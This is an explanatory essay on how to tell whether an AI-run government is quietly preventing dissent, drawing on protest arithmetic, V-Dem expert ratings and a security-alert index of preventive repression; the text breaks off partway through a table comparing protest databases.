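# Measuring Whether AI-Run Government Suppresses Dissent Behind Good Outcomes

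## Why a contented public and a silenced one can look the same

AI-mediated governance is government in which AI systems make, prepare or carry out a large share of administrative decisions, such as who receives a benefit, which business gets an inspection or whose permit application is reviewed first. This includes a welfare office where a model scores each claim and a clerk signs the result, but not a ministry whose staff only use a chatbot to edit their letters. The term applies to both democracies and dictatorships.

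An AI-run government might raise incomes, reduce crime and issue permits within minutes. It might also know a great deal about its citizens and act on that knowledge before any of them had organised against it. Someone trying to find out whether citizens had lost the ability to oppose their rulers would probably start with how often they protest and how many say they approve of the government. These measures are not enough to tell, because satisfied and frightened people both tend to protest little and say they approve.

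### Contestation, dissent and repression

What the citizens may have lost is contestation, the real ability of people to oppose, criticise, challenge and replace those who govern. The idea owes its standard form to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl, in *Polyarchy* (1971), assumed that a democracy must keep responding to the preferences of its citizens, and that it will do so over time only if they can form preferences, express them to each other and to the government, and have them count equally. In a large country he thought this took at least eight guarantees:

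- freedom to form and join organisations
- freedom of expression
- the right to vote
- eligibility for public office
- politicians' freedom to campaign for public backing
- access to information that does not all come from one source
- elections that are fair and freely held
- institutions that make policy depend on votes and other expressions of preference

Dahl drew two scales from this list. Public contestation is the extent to which a regime permits opposition, and inclusiveness is the share of the population entitled to take part. A regime can rank high on one and low on the other. Britain at the end of the eighteenth century had a well-developed system of contestation, but it was open to only a tiny fraction of its people. The Soviet Union gave everyone a vote but had almost no contestation. Turnout and participation figures are therefore poor evidence of whether anyone can oppose the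 government.

Dahl assumes the link between responsiveness and opposition and does not argue for it at length. An enthusiast for AI government could deny the link, since software that reads people's wants from their behaviour could perhaps keep a government responsive without any opposition. Even then, citizens would have no remedy if the government stopped working for them, so contestation needs measuring separately from results. It may also need measuring below the national level. Dahl's book covers only national regimes, but he remarked that self-government in Yugoslavia's lower units gave people there more openings for contestation than Argentines or Brazilians had, even though Yugoslavia was a one-party state.

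Dissent here means any act of opposition, from a complaint or a critical post to a strike or a protest. Political scientists often define it more narrowly. Ritter and Conrad (2016), in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, count only collective action outside official channels. The wider definition suits a state that can deal with a complaint long before it grows into a protest.

A state can repress dissent after it appears, as when police beat or arrest protesters, or prevent it from appearing, as when the state detains the organisers or closes the square. Ritter and Conrad call these responsive and preventive repression, and list curfews, surveillance, infiltration and limits on assembly among the preventive tools. Responsive repression tends to leave witnesses and injuries, but successful preventive repression may leave only an absence of protest, which an observer would also see in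 a country without grievances.

### Two states with the same protest count

A little arithmetic makes the difficulty exact. Let *g* be the share of people with a grievance, *v* the chance that an aggrieved person tries to act on it, and *b* the chance that the state blocks the attempt. The chance that a randomly chosen citizen visibly protests is then

*g* × *v* × (1 − *b*).

In State A, 5% of people have a grievance, 40% of those people try to protest, and the state blocks nobody, so the protest rate is 0.05 × 0.4 × 1 = 2%. In State B, 50% have a grievance, 10% of those people try to protest, and the state blocks 60% of the attempts, so the rate is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 2%. If each state has ten million people, each has 200,000 protesters, but 500,000 people have a grievance in State A and five million do in State B.

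| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a grievance | 500,000 | 5,000,000 |
| People who try to act on it | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| People the state blocks | 0 | 300,000 |
| People who visibly protest | 200,000 | 200,000 |

An observer who has only the bottom row cannot tell which country is which, however accurate the count of marchers, because there is one equation with three unknowns. Tracking the figure over time does not help much either. If the rate doubled to 4%, it could mean that grievances had doubled in State A, or that State B had loosened its controls and now blocked 20% of attempts instead of 60%.

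Evidence on any one of the three quantities separates A from B, though each leaves something out. Dividing the protest rate by a good estimate of *g* gives the share of aggrieved people who become visible, which is 40% in State A and 4% in State B. That gap shows that something keeps people in State B off the streets, but not whether it is fear or the police. An estimate of *b* makes it possible to calculate the share of the population that tried to protest, which is 2% in A and 5% in B. But a State C where half the people have a grievance, 4% of them act and the state blocks no one would also have a protest rate of 2%. A search for blocked protests there would find nothing, because fear stopped most aggrieved people from trying to protest.

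Evidence on *v* is the hardest to interpret. A person with a grievance may stay at home out of fear or laziness, or because a complaint to the right office fixed the problem last time. A low *v* would be a bad sign if fear caused it, but a fairly good one if people stayed at home because complaints worked.

### What people say when asked

The obvious way to learn *g* is to ask people, but they may engage in preference falsification, which means stating in public an opinion that differs from the one they hold in private. *Sparks and prairie fires*, by the economist Timur Kuran (1989), builds a theory of revolution on this idea. Each person in the model has a private preference between the government and the opposition and must choose which side to support in public. The choice depends on reputation and integrity. Taking a side brings rewards, which grow with the number of people already on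 it. People lose integrity when they profess what they do not believe, and they lose more the further their public view is from their private one. They ignore how their choice would affect the country, since a single voice changes almost nothing.

Each person therefore has a tipping point, the size of visible opposition at which joining it becomes worthwhile. The more someone dislikes the government, the smaller that opposition needs to be, but even lukewarm supporters will join one that is large enough. As long as the opposition looks small, private dislike can spread through most of a population while public support barely changes. A minor event can then bring a few people out, prompting others to join them until public support collapses.

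Kuran's main example is Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah left, a CIA study concluded that the country was an island of stability. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as that December, his aides were looking for a country that would take him in when his French visa expired. If Khomeini could not estimate *g* in Iran, a pollster would have had little chance of doing so.

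Approval ratings have the same problem, as the two invented states show. Suppose everyone in State A answers honestly and 95% approve. In State B, only half the population sincerely approves, but if nine in ten of the rest say they approve because it is safer, State B also reports 95% approval.

Kuran's evidence has a weakness, however, because he chose revolutions that took the world by surprise. In every country in his sample, public calm had hidden discontent. Countries where the calm was sincere had no revolution, so the sample excludes them. The theory shows that public support can be insincere but gives no way to estimate how often it is. Without independent evidence about private opinion, the theory is also a little too hard to disprove, because a revolt would confirm that people had been pretending, but continued calm would not show that they were sincere.

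### Governments and dissidents anticipate each other

The formula treats *g*, *v* and *b* as fixed numbers, but Ritter and Conrad argue that governments and their opponents each act on what they expect the other to do. People stay at home if they expect to be beaten, which lowers *v*, and governments that expect a protest arrest its leaders beforehand, which raises *b*. When both sides expect the worst of each other, there may be hardly any dissent or repression to record.

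This complicates the seemingly settled finding that governments respond to dissent with repression, which scholars accepted so widely that it became known as the "Law of Coercive Responsiveness". Ritter and Conrad think it holds only in some places. Where a government uses preventive repression, only the most determined groups still protest. Repression has already failed to stop them once, so the government may reasonably try harsher measures or give in, and more protest does not reliably bring more suppression. Where a government does not use prevention, a show of force would scare off many of the protesters, so force is the natural response.

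Testing this requires something that affects protest but is unrelated to what either side expects. Ritter and Conrad used rainfall, with a method called instrumental variables. They first predicted how much dissent a place would see on a given day from that day's rainfall, then tested whether the predicted dissent was associated with repression. The reasoning is that heavy rain keeps hesitant protesters at home but doesn't affect an official's decision to order repression, because the official is indoors.

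The African data cover 1,159 provinces in 54 countries daily from 1990 to 2012, about six million province-days, with protests, riots and strikes taken from newswire reports. The American data cover the 48 contiguous states from 1974 to 1995. Since prevention is mostly hidden, the study did not try to measure it. It split the African sample by a democracy score and treated non-democracies as the governments likely to use prevention, on the assumption that constraining institutions penalize governments for unprovoked repression.

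In the African data, each additional dissent event was associated with 0.23 more events that met repression, which supports the old law that governments respond to dissent with repression. When the analysis uses rainfall as an instrument for dissent, this relationship disappears in the non-democracies but remains in the democracies and the United States.

Ritter and Monroe (2024) corrected the article (Conrad now publishes as Monroe). The original analysis had left a category of organised dissent out of the African count, and a coding error had corrupted one of the American rainfall variables. The table compares the corrected estimates with those in an earlier manuscript of the article. Each estimate is the effect of one more dissent event on the number of events met with repression, with its standard error in brackets.

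| Sample | Manuscript | 2024 correction |
|---|---|---|
| African non-democracies | 0.010 (0.058) | 0.002 (0.055) |
| African democracies | 0.271 (0.068) | 0.271 (0.067) |
| US states | 0.397 (0.088) | 0.297 (0.070) |

The African results hardly change. The American estimate falls by a quarter but stays clearly positive. The number of state-days drops from 699,610 to 385,440, which is exactly 48 states times 22 years of 365 days, so the old count exceeded the number of state-days in the period. Ritter and Monroe say their conclusions stand, which seems fair given these numbers. The gap between African democracies and non-democracies is about three times its standard error, and the estimate for non-democracies is precise enough to exclude an effect as large as 0.23.

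That precision depends on the method, which has been heavily criticized. Rain is a valid instrument only if it affects repression solely through dissent. In *Rain, rain, go away* (2025), Mellon points out that social scientists have used weather to stand in for many different causes, each of which is another possible route, and he counts 194 potential violations. One possible violation here is that a downpour may keep reporters at home as well as protesters, since the African data come from reporters.

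The standard errors may also be too small. *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (2023) reports an attempt to replicate 13 years of such studies from three leading journals. The attempt succeeded for 67 articles, including the rainfall article, and many of the studies appear to have understated their uncertainty. Neighbouring provinces share their weather and strikes last for days, so six million province-days hold much less information than six million independent observations would.

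The corrected tables also contain an odd result. The coefficients on both measures of rain, the day's total and its share of the year's rainfall, change sign between African democracies and non-democracies. The measures overlap, so their coefficients are hard to interpret separately. Still, if rain simply kept people indoors, one would expect it to do so under either kind of government.

The split by democracy score also reflects every other difference between democracies and dictatorships, including how freely newspapers report a beating. The rainfall result is best taken as moderate support for an argument that was already plausible. If the argument is right, a low count of police violence is no better a sign of freedom than a low count of protests.

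### The case that quiet means satisfaction

Some non-democratic governments, however, may be popular because they perform well. One credible theory of why they would want to be is the authoritarian bargain, in which rulers supply material benefits and citizens give up political rights. *The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains* (Desai, Olofsgård and Yousef, 2009) starts from the problem that rulers who rely on repression alone never know which of their apparent supporters are plotting against them.

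In their model the ruler controls a pot of money *R* and chooses how much of it, *S*, to pay out to *N* citizens. The ruler also chooses a policy *x*, which can lie nearer to the ruler's wishes or to theirs. Citizens accept the offer if it is worth at least as much to them as an uprising that succeeds with probability *p*:

*u*(*S*/*N*) + *v*(*x*) ≥ *p*[*u*(*R*/*N*) + 1] + (1 − *p*)*v*(*x*ᵈ).

Here *u* is the value of money to a citizen and *v*( ) is the value of policy, unrelated to the *v* in the protest example. On the right, a successful uprising gives citizens all the money and their favourite policy, worth 1, while a failed one leaves them with no payments and the ruler's favourite policy, *x*ᵈ. The ruler offers the mix of money and influence that prevents rebellion while giving up as little as possible.

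When an uprising becomes more likely to succeed, the ruler has to offer more payments and more influence. Desai and colleagues let the probability of success, *p*, depend on the government's capacity for repression, so in their model anything that makes rebellion hopeless, such as powerful surveillance, should shrink both. A government that stayed generous while its control tightened would need some motive the model leaves out, such as concern for its citizens.

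They tested the theory on 80 non-democracies between 1975 and 1999 and found that welfare spending and political rights generally moved as predicted, except that the bargain tended to break down in military and highly repressive regimes. The data describe what governments gave but not whether the recipients were content, and the researchers remark that scholars have rarely investigated support for the regime in non-democratic states.

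Even so, the public may well be content, which in the example would mean that *g* is low. People care about wages, safe streets and clinics that open on time, and many care about these more than about the right to found a party. A government that delivers them may need little repression, and dictatorships, as Desai and colleagues put it, "are not repressive by definition". Anyone who assumes that such a public must be secretly discontented has assumed the answer to the question being studied.

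Public contentment doesn't show that people can still challenge their government, because they may have given up political rights in exchange for good outcomes. They can be pleased with a government they have no means of removing. Satisfaction and the ability to object therefore have to be measured separately, and neither can be measured by assuming that public calm is always a sign of fear.

Any usable indicator must therefore be able to show that a government is popular and is not repressing anyone. In State A, an index of prevention built on advance security alerts should find almost no prevention, and survey experiments that let people disclose a sensitive opinion safely should find about as much approval as a direct question does. An indicator that would report repression even in State A is no use for detecting it in State B.

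## Expert ratings of democracy: what V-Dem would and would not see

An expert-coded index scores a country using specialists' ratings. It seems well suited to comparing State A and State B, which had the same number of protesters, because a specialist who lives in State B may know that the police turn marchers back before they reach the square. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project run from the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, produces the best-known index of this kind and updates its ratings of 182 countries every year.

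V-Dem's expert scores measure something other than public approval, and the two can move in opposite directions. FREE Policy Briefs compared V-Dem's ratings with Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey. Satisfaction with democracy had risen in almost all Eastern European countries, including Poland and Hungary, where the experts' scores had fallen the most. The experts may have been too harsh, or the public may have cared less about courts and newspapers than the experts did.

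### From five opinions to one score

*V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) explains how the project turns expert opinions into numbers. V-Dem looks for at least five experts on each topic in each country, and the latest round averaged 5.1. Most are academics, and normally at least three of the five must be nationals or permanent residents of the country they rate. V-Dem turns away people with close ties to political parties or senior officials. It keeps the experts' names secret because some governments might punish them and others might try to influence their answers.

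Experts answer many questions on a scale from 0 to 4, with a description of each step. On a question about election violence by people outside the government, for example, 0 means widespread violence with many people dead or displaced, 2 means limited outbursts for a day or two in a small part of the country, and 4 means no violence. Experts also state how confident they are in each answer.

Even with these descriptions, one expert's 2 may be another's 3. V-Dem deals with this through an item response model, a technique from psychology and educational testing. Let *z* be the true condition of a country on a continuous scale. An expert perceives *z* plus some error *e*, and gives the answer *k* when this perception falls between two personal thresholds:

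*τ*ₖ < *z* + *e* ≤ *τ*ₖ₊₁.

A strict expert, who has high thresholds, is different from an unreliable one, who makes large errors. Suppose *z* is 0.5 and two experts both perceive it perfectly. If the first answers 3 for any value above 0.3 and the second only for values above 0.8, they may answer 3 and 2 about the same facts.

V-Dem cannot tell from those two answers alone who is strict. About 600 experts have rated additional countries over many years, which helps V-Dem compare the standards of experts in different places. Experts can also rate vignettes, short descriptions of invented cases. Everyone who reads a vignette has the same facts, so differences in their ratings mostly reflect different standards. If the second expert keeps giving 2 where others give 3, the model estimates higher thresholds for that person and adjusts for them in the rating of the real country.

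The model produces a range of plausible values for each country and year. For its indices, V-Dem publishes the middle value and an interval that contains 68% of the probability. The interval widens when experts disagree or when few of them answered.

### How the Liberal Democracy Index combines the ratings

V-Dem combines related questions into components and then combines the components. Its Electoral Democracy Index, *P*, follows Dahl's account of what a large democracy needs. It has five parts, each scored from 0 to 1: elected officials (*E*), clean elections (*C*), freedom of association (*A*), suffrage (*S*) and freedom of expression (*F*). The formula is

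*P* = ½(*E* × *C* × *A* × *S* × *F*) + ½(*E*/8 + *C*/4 + *A*/4 + *S*/8 + *F*/4).

A low score on any one part keeps the product low, and a zero makes it zero, whereas in the weighted average a high score on one part can offset a low score on another.

The Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) then brings in a liberal component, *L*. This is the average of three scores: equality before the law and individual liberty, the courts' power to restrain the executive, and the legislature's power to do the same. With *Q* standing for *P* raised to the power 1.585,

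LDI = ¼*Q* + ¼*L* + ½(*Q* × *L*).

The odd exponent is there so that a country with an electoral score of 0.5 and a perfect liberal score gets exactly 0.5 overall.

These formulas do not include income, safety or the speed of public services. Coppedge and colleagues treat economic development as a possible cause of democracy, not part of its definition. An AI-run government therefore could not raise its LDI just by paying benefits on time, unless good service led the experts to rate it more generously on other questions.

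### The questions closest to hidden repression

Freedom of expression matters most here. Our World in Data's *Freedom of expression index* (2025) explains that V-Dem's index on the subject measures how far the government respects press freedom, the "freedom of ordinary people to discuss political matters at home" and in public, and academic and cultural expression. The index's components include censorship, harassment of journalists and self-censorship in the media.

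Self-censorship is especially useful to measure because it is evidence of dissent that was prevented before it was expressed. When a newspaper drops a story out of fear, the government has nothing to censor, but the reporters know what happened and may tell an expert. In the protest formula, censorship and harassment are evidence about blocked attempts (*b*), while self-censorship is evidence about people's willingness to try (*v*). V-Dem has no comparable measure of grievances (*g*).

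V-Dem also asks whether the government represses civil society organisations, and a separate survey on civic and academic space covers peaceful assembly and universities' freedom to research and teach. The questions about technology come from a partner, the Digital Society Project. Its *DSP Codebook v8* (2026) includes a question about how likely a citizen is to be arrested for posting political content against the government online. Other questions cover internet censorship and social media monitoring.

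The LDI includes the repression of civil society but not the digital questions. A government could begin monitoring every political post in the country without directly affecting its LDI score. The score would fall only if experts noticed the consequences, such as people becoming more careful about what they discussed. Anyone using V-Dem to study an AI-run government should therefore start with the individual indicators.

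### What the 2026 report found

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) says the world has become much less democratic in twenty years. It uses "autocratizing" for any country that is becoming less democratic, whether it began as a democracy or a dictatorship.

| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries autocratizing | 12 | 44 |
| Countries democratizing | 27 | 18 |
| Countries where freedom of expression is deteriorating | 7 | 44 |
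| Share of people living in autocracies | 50% | 74% |
| Share of people living in liberal democracies | 17% | 7% |

At the end of 2025 there were 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. Media censorship had worsened in 32 of the 44 autocratizing countries, and repression of civil society in 30. The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy when its score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a year. That drop moved it from 20th to 51st among 179 countries, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented*.

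V-Dem's leaders disagree about how alarming the wider trend is. In a commentary printed in the report by Nord and colleagues, four of the five principal investigators call some of the report's conclusions overstated. They point out that the average LDI fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 in 2025, and that 175 of the 179 countries had no statistically significant change. They also object to the report's emphasis on population-weighted averages, which India and the United States heavily influence. Democracy is back to its 1978 level when countries are weighted by population, but to its 1995 level when they are weighted equally.

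For an AI-run government, the rule for calling a country autocratizing matters more than the world average. Nord and colleagues look for yearly falls of more than 0.01 in the Electoral Democracy Index that add up to more than 0.1 within several years. That threshold is quite high for a government that leaves elections alone. An invented country that scores 1 for elected officials and suffrage, 0.9 for clean elections, and 0.6 for both association and expression has an electoral score of 0.55. If its freedom of expression score then drops by a third, to 0.4, its electoral score falls to 0.47. The country still does not count as autocratizing, though the fall of 0.08 would just put it on the report's watchlist, which starts at 0.075.

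### Kuwait and Singapore

Kuwait and Singapore are prosperous states with limited contestation, and both score much lower on V-Dem than on the United Nations' Human Development Index (HDI). The HDI combines life expectancy, schooling and income per head into a score between 0 and 1, and the UN's top category starts at 0.8. The *Human Development Report 2025* gives 2023 scores of about 0.85 for Kuwait and about 0.95 for Singapore.

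| | Kuwait | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| HDI, 2023 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Liberal Democracy Index, 2025 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Electoral Democracy Index, 2025 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Liberal component, 2025 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Participatory component, 2025 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The HDI and the LDI have different units, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless, but we can compare the directions in which they move. In May 2024 Kuwait's Emir dissolved the National Assembly and suspended it indefinitely, along with some articles of the constitution. By 2025 the country's LDI had fallen by 0.167, more than half of its 2023 value of about 0.30. Closing a parliament does not shorten lives or schooling, at least not soon, so there is no reason to expect a matching fall in the HDI.

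V-Dem added Kuwait to its main list of autocratizing countries in March 2026, about 22 months after the suspension. Its 2025 report had not included Kuwait on that list, on its watchlist, or among the "near misses", which need a fall of only 0.05. One reason for the delay may be that yearly scores are averages over the days of the year, so the 2024 score still included the months before the Emir acted. The HDI is slower still, and if the UN keeps its present two-year lag, the figure for 2025 will come out in 2027.

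Suspending a parliament is also among the easiest political changes to notice. Cambodia, another newcomer to the 2026 list, is a better guide to what gradual tightening would look like. Its decline began in 2015, but each year's loss was so small that it took a decade for the losses to add up to an episode. Once a decline passes the threshold, the method dates it back to the year it began, so the historical record improves with time, but this is less useful to anyone who wants a warning.

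Singapore's gap is large, but no recent fall in democracy has widened it. The country is on neither list and is not among the near misses. V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy, meaning it holds multiparty elections but falls short on the freedoms that would make them democratic. Denmark is also rich and orderly and has an LDI of 0.88, so those qualities do not in themselves lower a country's score.

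The components are more informative than the total. Singapore's liberal component is 0.77, slightly above the United States' 0.75, though the difference is well within the margin of error. Its participatory component is 0.14, which ranks 167th and is close to Qatar's. That score is probably low partly because the component counts elected local and regional governments, and Singapore is a single city. The LDI omits the participatory component, so someone who looked only at the LDI would not see that Singapore combines fairly strong legal protections with so little participation.

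A small decline in Singapore would be hard to detect. Its LDI of 0.36 has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the 68% interval runs from roughly 0.32 to 0.40. If later intervals were equally wide, the score would have to fall by about 0.08, more than a fifth of its value, before the old and new intervals stopped overlapping. Very closed countries can score too low to fall by the more than 0.1 that would put them on the list. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has an LDI of 0.08 and an electoral score of 0.10.

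### Whether the experts have become too pessimistic

These comparisons over time assume that experts keep the same standards from year to year. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned this in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They gathered indicators that require little judgement, such as whether governing parties lose elections and whether leaders get around term limits, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. One possible explanation for the difference from expert ratings is that experts who kept reading about a crisis of democracy had begun to rate more harshly. Another is that leaders had moved to subtler methods that don't affect these indicators. Little and Meng could not rule out the second explanation, but they thought the existing evidence did not justify it.

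V-Dem's correction for strict and lenient experts cannot detect a shift that all experts share. Suppose every expert becomes harsher by the same amount, *d*, and now rates a country *z* − *d* instead of *z*. Comparing experts with one another would not reveal the shift, because *d* cancels out, and a real worldwide decline of the same size would produce identical ratings. Vignettes could help because they describe invented countries, which never change. If experts rated the same vignette lower each year, their standards must have risen. But vignettes would catch only a change in standards. An expert who had become more willing to believe bad news about a real country could still rate the vignettes as before.

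Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argued that Little and Meng's indicators cover only a narrow part of democracy, and they saw little support for the idea that growing expert bias explained the decline. The 2026 commentary by V-Dem's investigators fits the first argument. In countries that still hold elections, the average quality of those elections has stayed flat, and the decline began with freedom of expression and association. Counting how often governments lose elections would miss most of that decline. But biased experts might produce the same pattern, because rating freedom of expression takes more judgement than recording an election result.

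In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), Weitzel and colleagues trained a model to predict countries' scores on democracy indices using only easily observed features of democracy. If experts had become harsher while the facts stayed the same, the published scores would fall below the predicted ones. They applied this "observable-to-subjective score mapping" to Freedom House, Polity and V-Dem. The predicted scores showed backsliding, but it began later and was milder than some of the original indices suggested, a modest decline at most. Freedom House's scores in particular did not follow the observable facts.

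This is probably the most useful evidence in the dispute, because it allows for both some real decline and some exaggeration. Its weakness is that the model relies on facts that accompanied past repression. If a government repressed people without changing those facts, the model would predict no decline, and an expert who correctly reported one would look biased.

*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt and colleagues, 2025), a V-Dem working paper, examines how experts' pessimism bears on their assessment of backsliding. V-Dem also routinely checks for personal leanings by asking experts about their background and their idea of democracy, and having them rate several prominent countries from 0 to 100. Coppedge and colleagues found that only country of origin consistently predicted the ratings, with domestic experts rating more harshly. This is reassuring about ideology, but the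 check compares experts with one another, so it has the same difficulty detecting a mood they all share.

Pessimism among the raters could not plausibly explain all of the decline in countries such as Kuwait and Hungary. Counting all countries equally, the average LDI fell from 0.41 in 2012 to 0.372 in 2025. Even if pessimism caused that entire drop of about 0.04, it would account for only a quarter of Kuwait's fall and less than a tenth of Hungary's fall of 0.451. But a bias of that size could easily obscure the effect of an AI-run government whose repression lowered the score by a few hundredths.

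Such a government would also score well on Little and Meng's indicators if it held elections on time and respected term limits. Expert judgement would then be the only evidence in this debate that could reveal the repression, and there would be few hard facts to check it against.

### Repression that experts never hear about

Experts can rate only what they know. They will know about a new law or a closed newspaper, and those who live in the country may notice when their neighbours stop joking about officials. They do not need to understand how a surveillance system works to see that people are afraid of it. V-Dem therefore has a reasonable chance of detecting suppression by a government that frightens the public at large.

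Suppression is harder for experts to detect when the government leaves most people alone. If an AI system delayed permits and benefits for 2,000 likely organisers in a country of ten million, it would affect one person in 5,000. If five experts each knew 500 people, picked at random and without overlap, there would be about a 61% chance that none of them knew anyone affected. Specialists in civil society surely know more organisers than this assumes, but they would also have to learn that the delays were political, and the organisers themselves might think they had just been unlucky.

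The uncertainty interval would not show that experts had missed something, because it reflects how much they disagree and how many of them answered. Five experts who had all missed the same programme would agree, so the country could get a good score with a narrow interval. If one of them found out and gave a much lower rating, the model might attribute some of the difference to that expert's unreliability, since it estimates reliability partly from how well experts agree.

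More experts would help only if they had different sources of information. In Kuwait, for example, migrant workers have needed their employers' permission to travel abroad since July 2025, and must obtain it through an Interior Ministry website or phone app, according to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026). Any expert can read about this rule, but if permission were refused mainly to workers who had complained about their employers, an outsider would need the ministry's records or a great many interviews to find out. Freedom House, whose reports an expert might consult, shortened its Kuwait report this year because of budget constraints.

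V-Dem's annual schedule also makes it slow to show changes. It published its ratings for 2025 in March 2026, so an event in January 2025 took 14 months to appear, whereas a government could change an AI system's settings in an afternoon. A two-week crackdown takes up less than 4% of the year, so the yearly average dilutes it. Election ratings are even slower to change because experts answer most of the questions about elections only in election years. That is why the United States' score for clean elections did not move in 2025, even though Nord and colleagues list several threats to the 2026 midterms. If a government quietly discouraged people from standing for office during the four years between elections, it would keep its old score for clean elections until the next vote.

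## Inferring prevented protest from advance security alerts

Expert ratings come out once a year and depend on what the experts have heard. In *Surveillance of Repression*, Andirin, Neggers and colleagues (2025) try to detect prevention from the protests that do happen. If a government blocks every protest it can foresee, the only protests left will be those it did not foresee. An outsider who knows which protests people expected in advance can therefore learn something about those that never took place, even without a witness.

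Two events in Zimbabwe show why it is useful to infer prevented protests from security alerts. In March 2011 the authorities arrested organisers and sent out riot police after signs that the opposition planned to march, and no march took place. The Zimbabwean political scientist John Makumbe said afterwards that he was sure a protest would come, and that when it did "the state structure will be caught napping". In August 2018 soldiers fired on crowds after a disputed election, and the international press published videos and photographs. The United States expressed concern about the first event and imposed new sanctions over the second. A count of protests or injuries would include only the second.

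### The game between the opposition and the government

Andirin and colleagues describe prevention as a game with four steps:

1. Chance decides whether citizens have a grievance.
2. The opposition, which knows whether they do, announces a protest, plans one in secret or does nothing. An announcement is free, but secrecy takes effort.
3. The government hears any announcement and picks up clues about grievances and secret plans, for example from informers or digital surveillance. From these it estimates the probability *p* that a protest will happen.
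4. The government decides whether to block the protest by closing squares, cutting off the internet or sending police to likely meeting places. This costs it an amount *ρ*, because it disrupts business and ties up staff.

In the simplest version blocking always works. If a protest goes ahead, the government expects to lose *L*, which includes the risk of a revolution. Doing nothing costs it *p* × *L* on average, so it blocks whenever

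*p* × *L* > *ρ*, which is the same as *p* > *ρ*/*L*.

The ratio *ρ*/*L* is the government's cutoff. If the government loses 2 by blocking a protest and 10 if the protest happens, the cutoff is 0.2, and it blocks any protest it thinks is more than 20% likely. Preventiveness is one minus the cutoff, or 0.8 here. If the government loses at least as much by blocking as it would from the protest, it never blocks anything and its preventiveness is zero.

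The opposition takes the government's cutoff for blocking protests into account. When the cutoff is below 1, announcing a protest is useless, because the government becomes certain it will happen and blocks it. The opposition must then plan in secret or give up, and it plans in secret only if the benefit of a protest, multiplied by the chance of escaping notice, outweighs the effort. When the government never blocks anything, the opposition announces its protests, because announcing takes no effort. A single announced protest that goes ahead therefore shows that preventiveness is zero, and a highly preventive country should have very few predictable protests.

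Counting protests would not show this difference. Two countries may both have protests on half of all days, even if one government blocks any protest that is much more than 50% likely and the other blocks almost none. Only the country that blocks almost none will have many predictable protests.

Once a protest has begun, the government can still use force to stop it from growing into a revolution. Sanctions that punish the use of force raise *L* and lower the cutoff, which can give the government a reason to prevent more protests from starting. If *L* rises from 10 to 16, for instance, the cutoff falls from 0.2 to 0.125.

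### From security alerts to a monthly score

The data come from Crisis24, a risk management firm whose clients use its security alerts to plan travel and business. Clients want warning of protests, so the firm's analysts often report them in advance. Andirin and colleagues used the firm's alerts from 2010 to 2019 for 150 countries with at least a million people. The analysts usually wanted two reliable sources for an alert, and relied most on official sources and local media.

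One alert, published on 6 July 2018, warned that people in Arequipa, Peru, would march on 10 July over the cost of public transport. A computer program searches the alerts for words such as "protest" and "demonstration" and picks out the dates. The index for each country and month is then

preventiveness = 1 − *A*,

where *A* is 1 if the alerts flagged at least one protest in advance and 0 if they flagged none. Peru therefore scores 0 for July 2018. A month in which every protest took the analysts by surprise scores 1, and so does a month without any protests. A separate index of suppression is 1 if any alert that month reports arrests of protesters or the use of force against them.

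In a check of 96 alerts, the program found 71 protest dates, of which 57 were right. Trained clerks who read the same alerts found 119 dates, of which 81 were right, so they identified more protests but made more errors.

In Zimbabwe, the index shows a high level of prevention early in the decade, when Robert Mugabe was firmly in power. Protests and their suppression became more common later, after the economy declined, legal limits on dissent weakened and a new president took over. Together, the two indices suggest that Zimbabwe was repressive throughout the decade but changed its methods. Someone who tracked only violence against protesters might conclude that it became repressive late in the decade.

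A government may also notice signs of protest that never reach an alert. Andirin and colleagues therefore built an alternative index from a forecasting model that combines the alerts with the previous week's internet searches, news reports and Twitter posts about protest. They trained the model on odd years to forecast even ones, and vice versa. The score is one minus the highest probability of protest on any day of the month, so a month scores 0.3 if that probability is 70%. Monthly changes in this index and two other variants have correlations of about 0.95 or more with those in the simple index, so the main analysis uses the simple one.

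The close agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the forecasts depend almost entirely on the alerts. The program appears to record a protest on any date named in an alert, even if analysts wrote it beforehand. That would explain why an advance alert makes a protest practically certain in the forecasting model. If the police in Arequipa had sealed off the city centre on 10 July, the alert of 6 July would apparently still have counted as a protest that went ahead. In the theory, an announced protest is evidence of tolerance only if it takes place, so recording protests this way could make a government that blocks them look tolerant.

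### How well the index holds up

The first check used natural disasters, which scientists can measure without relying on the press. Crisis24 flagged a disaster in 89% of the country-months in which an alert system run by the United Nations and the European Commission had recorded a severe one. The most similar public database, a collection of American travel warnings, did so in 38%. Crisis24's figure was still 88% outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. This shows that its analysts follow events almost everywhere, but a government can keep a small protest out of the news much more easily than a cyclone.

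Comparisons with protest databases that specialists compiled are less flattering.

| Specialists' database | Protests listed | Share also in Crisis24 | Protests in Crisis24 | Share also in specialists' database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 17 days in 2017–2019 | 460 | 8% | 48 | 81% |
| Russia outside its two largest cities, one week in 2011 | 84 | 4% | 3 | 100% |
| China, 2010–2012 | 621 | 1.9% | 253 | 5.5% |
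| Chile, 2010–2019 | 31,754 | 1% | 711 | 60% |

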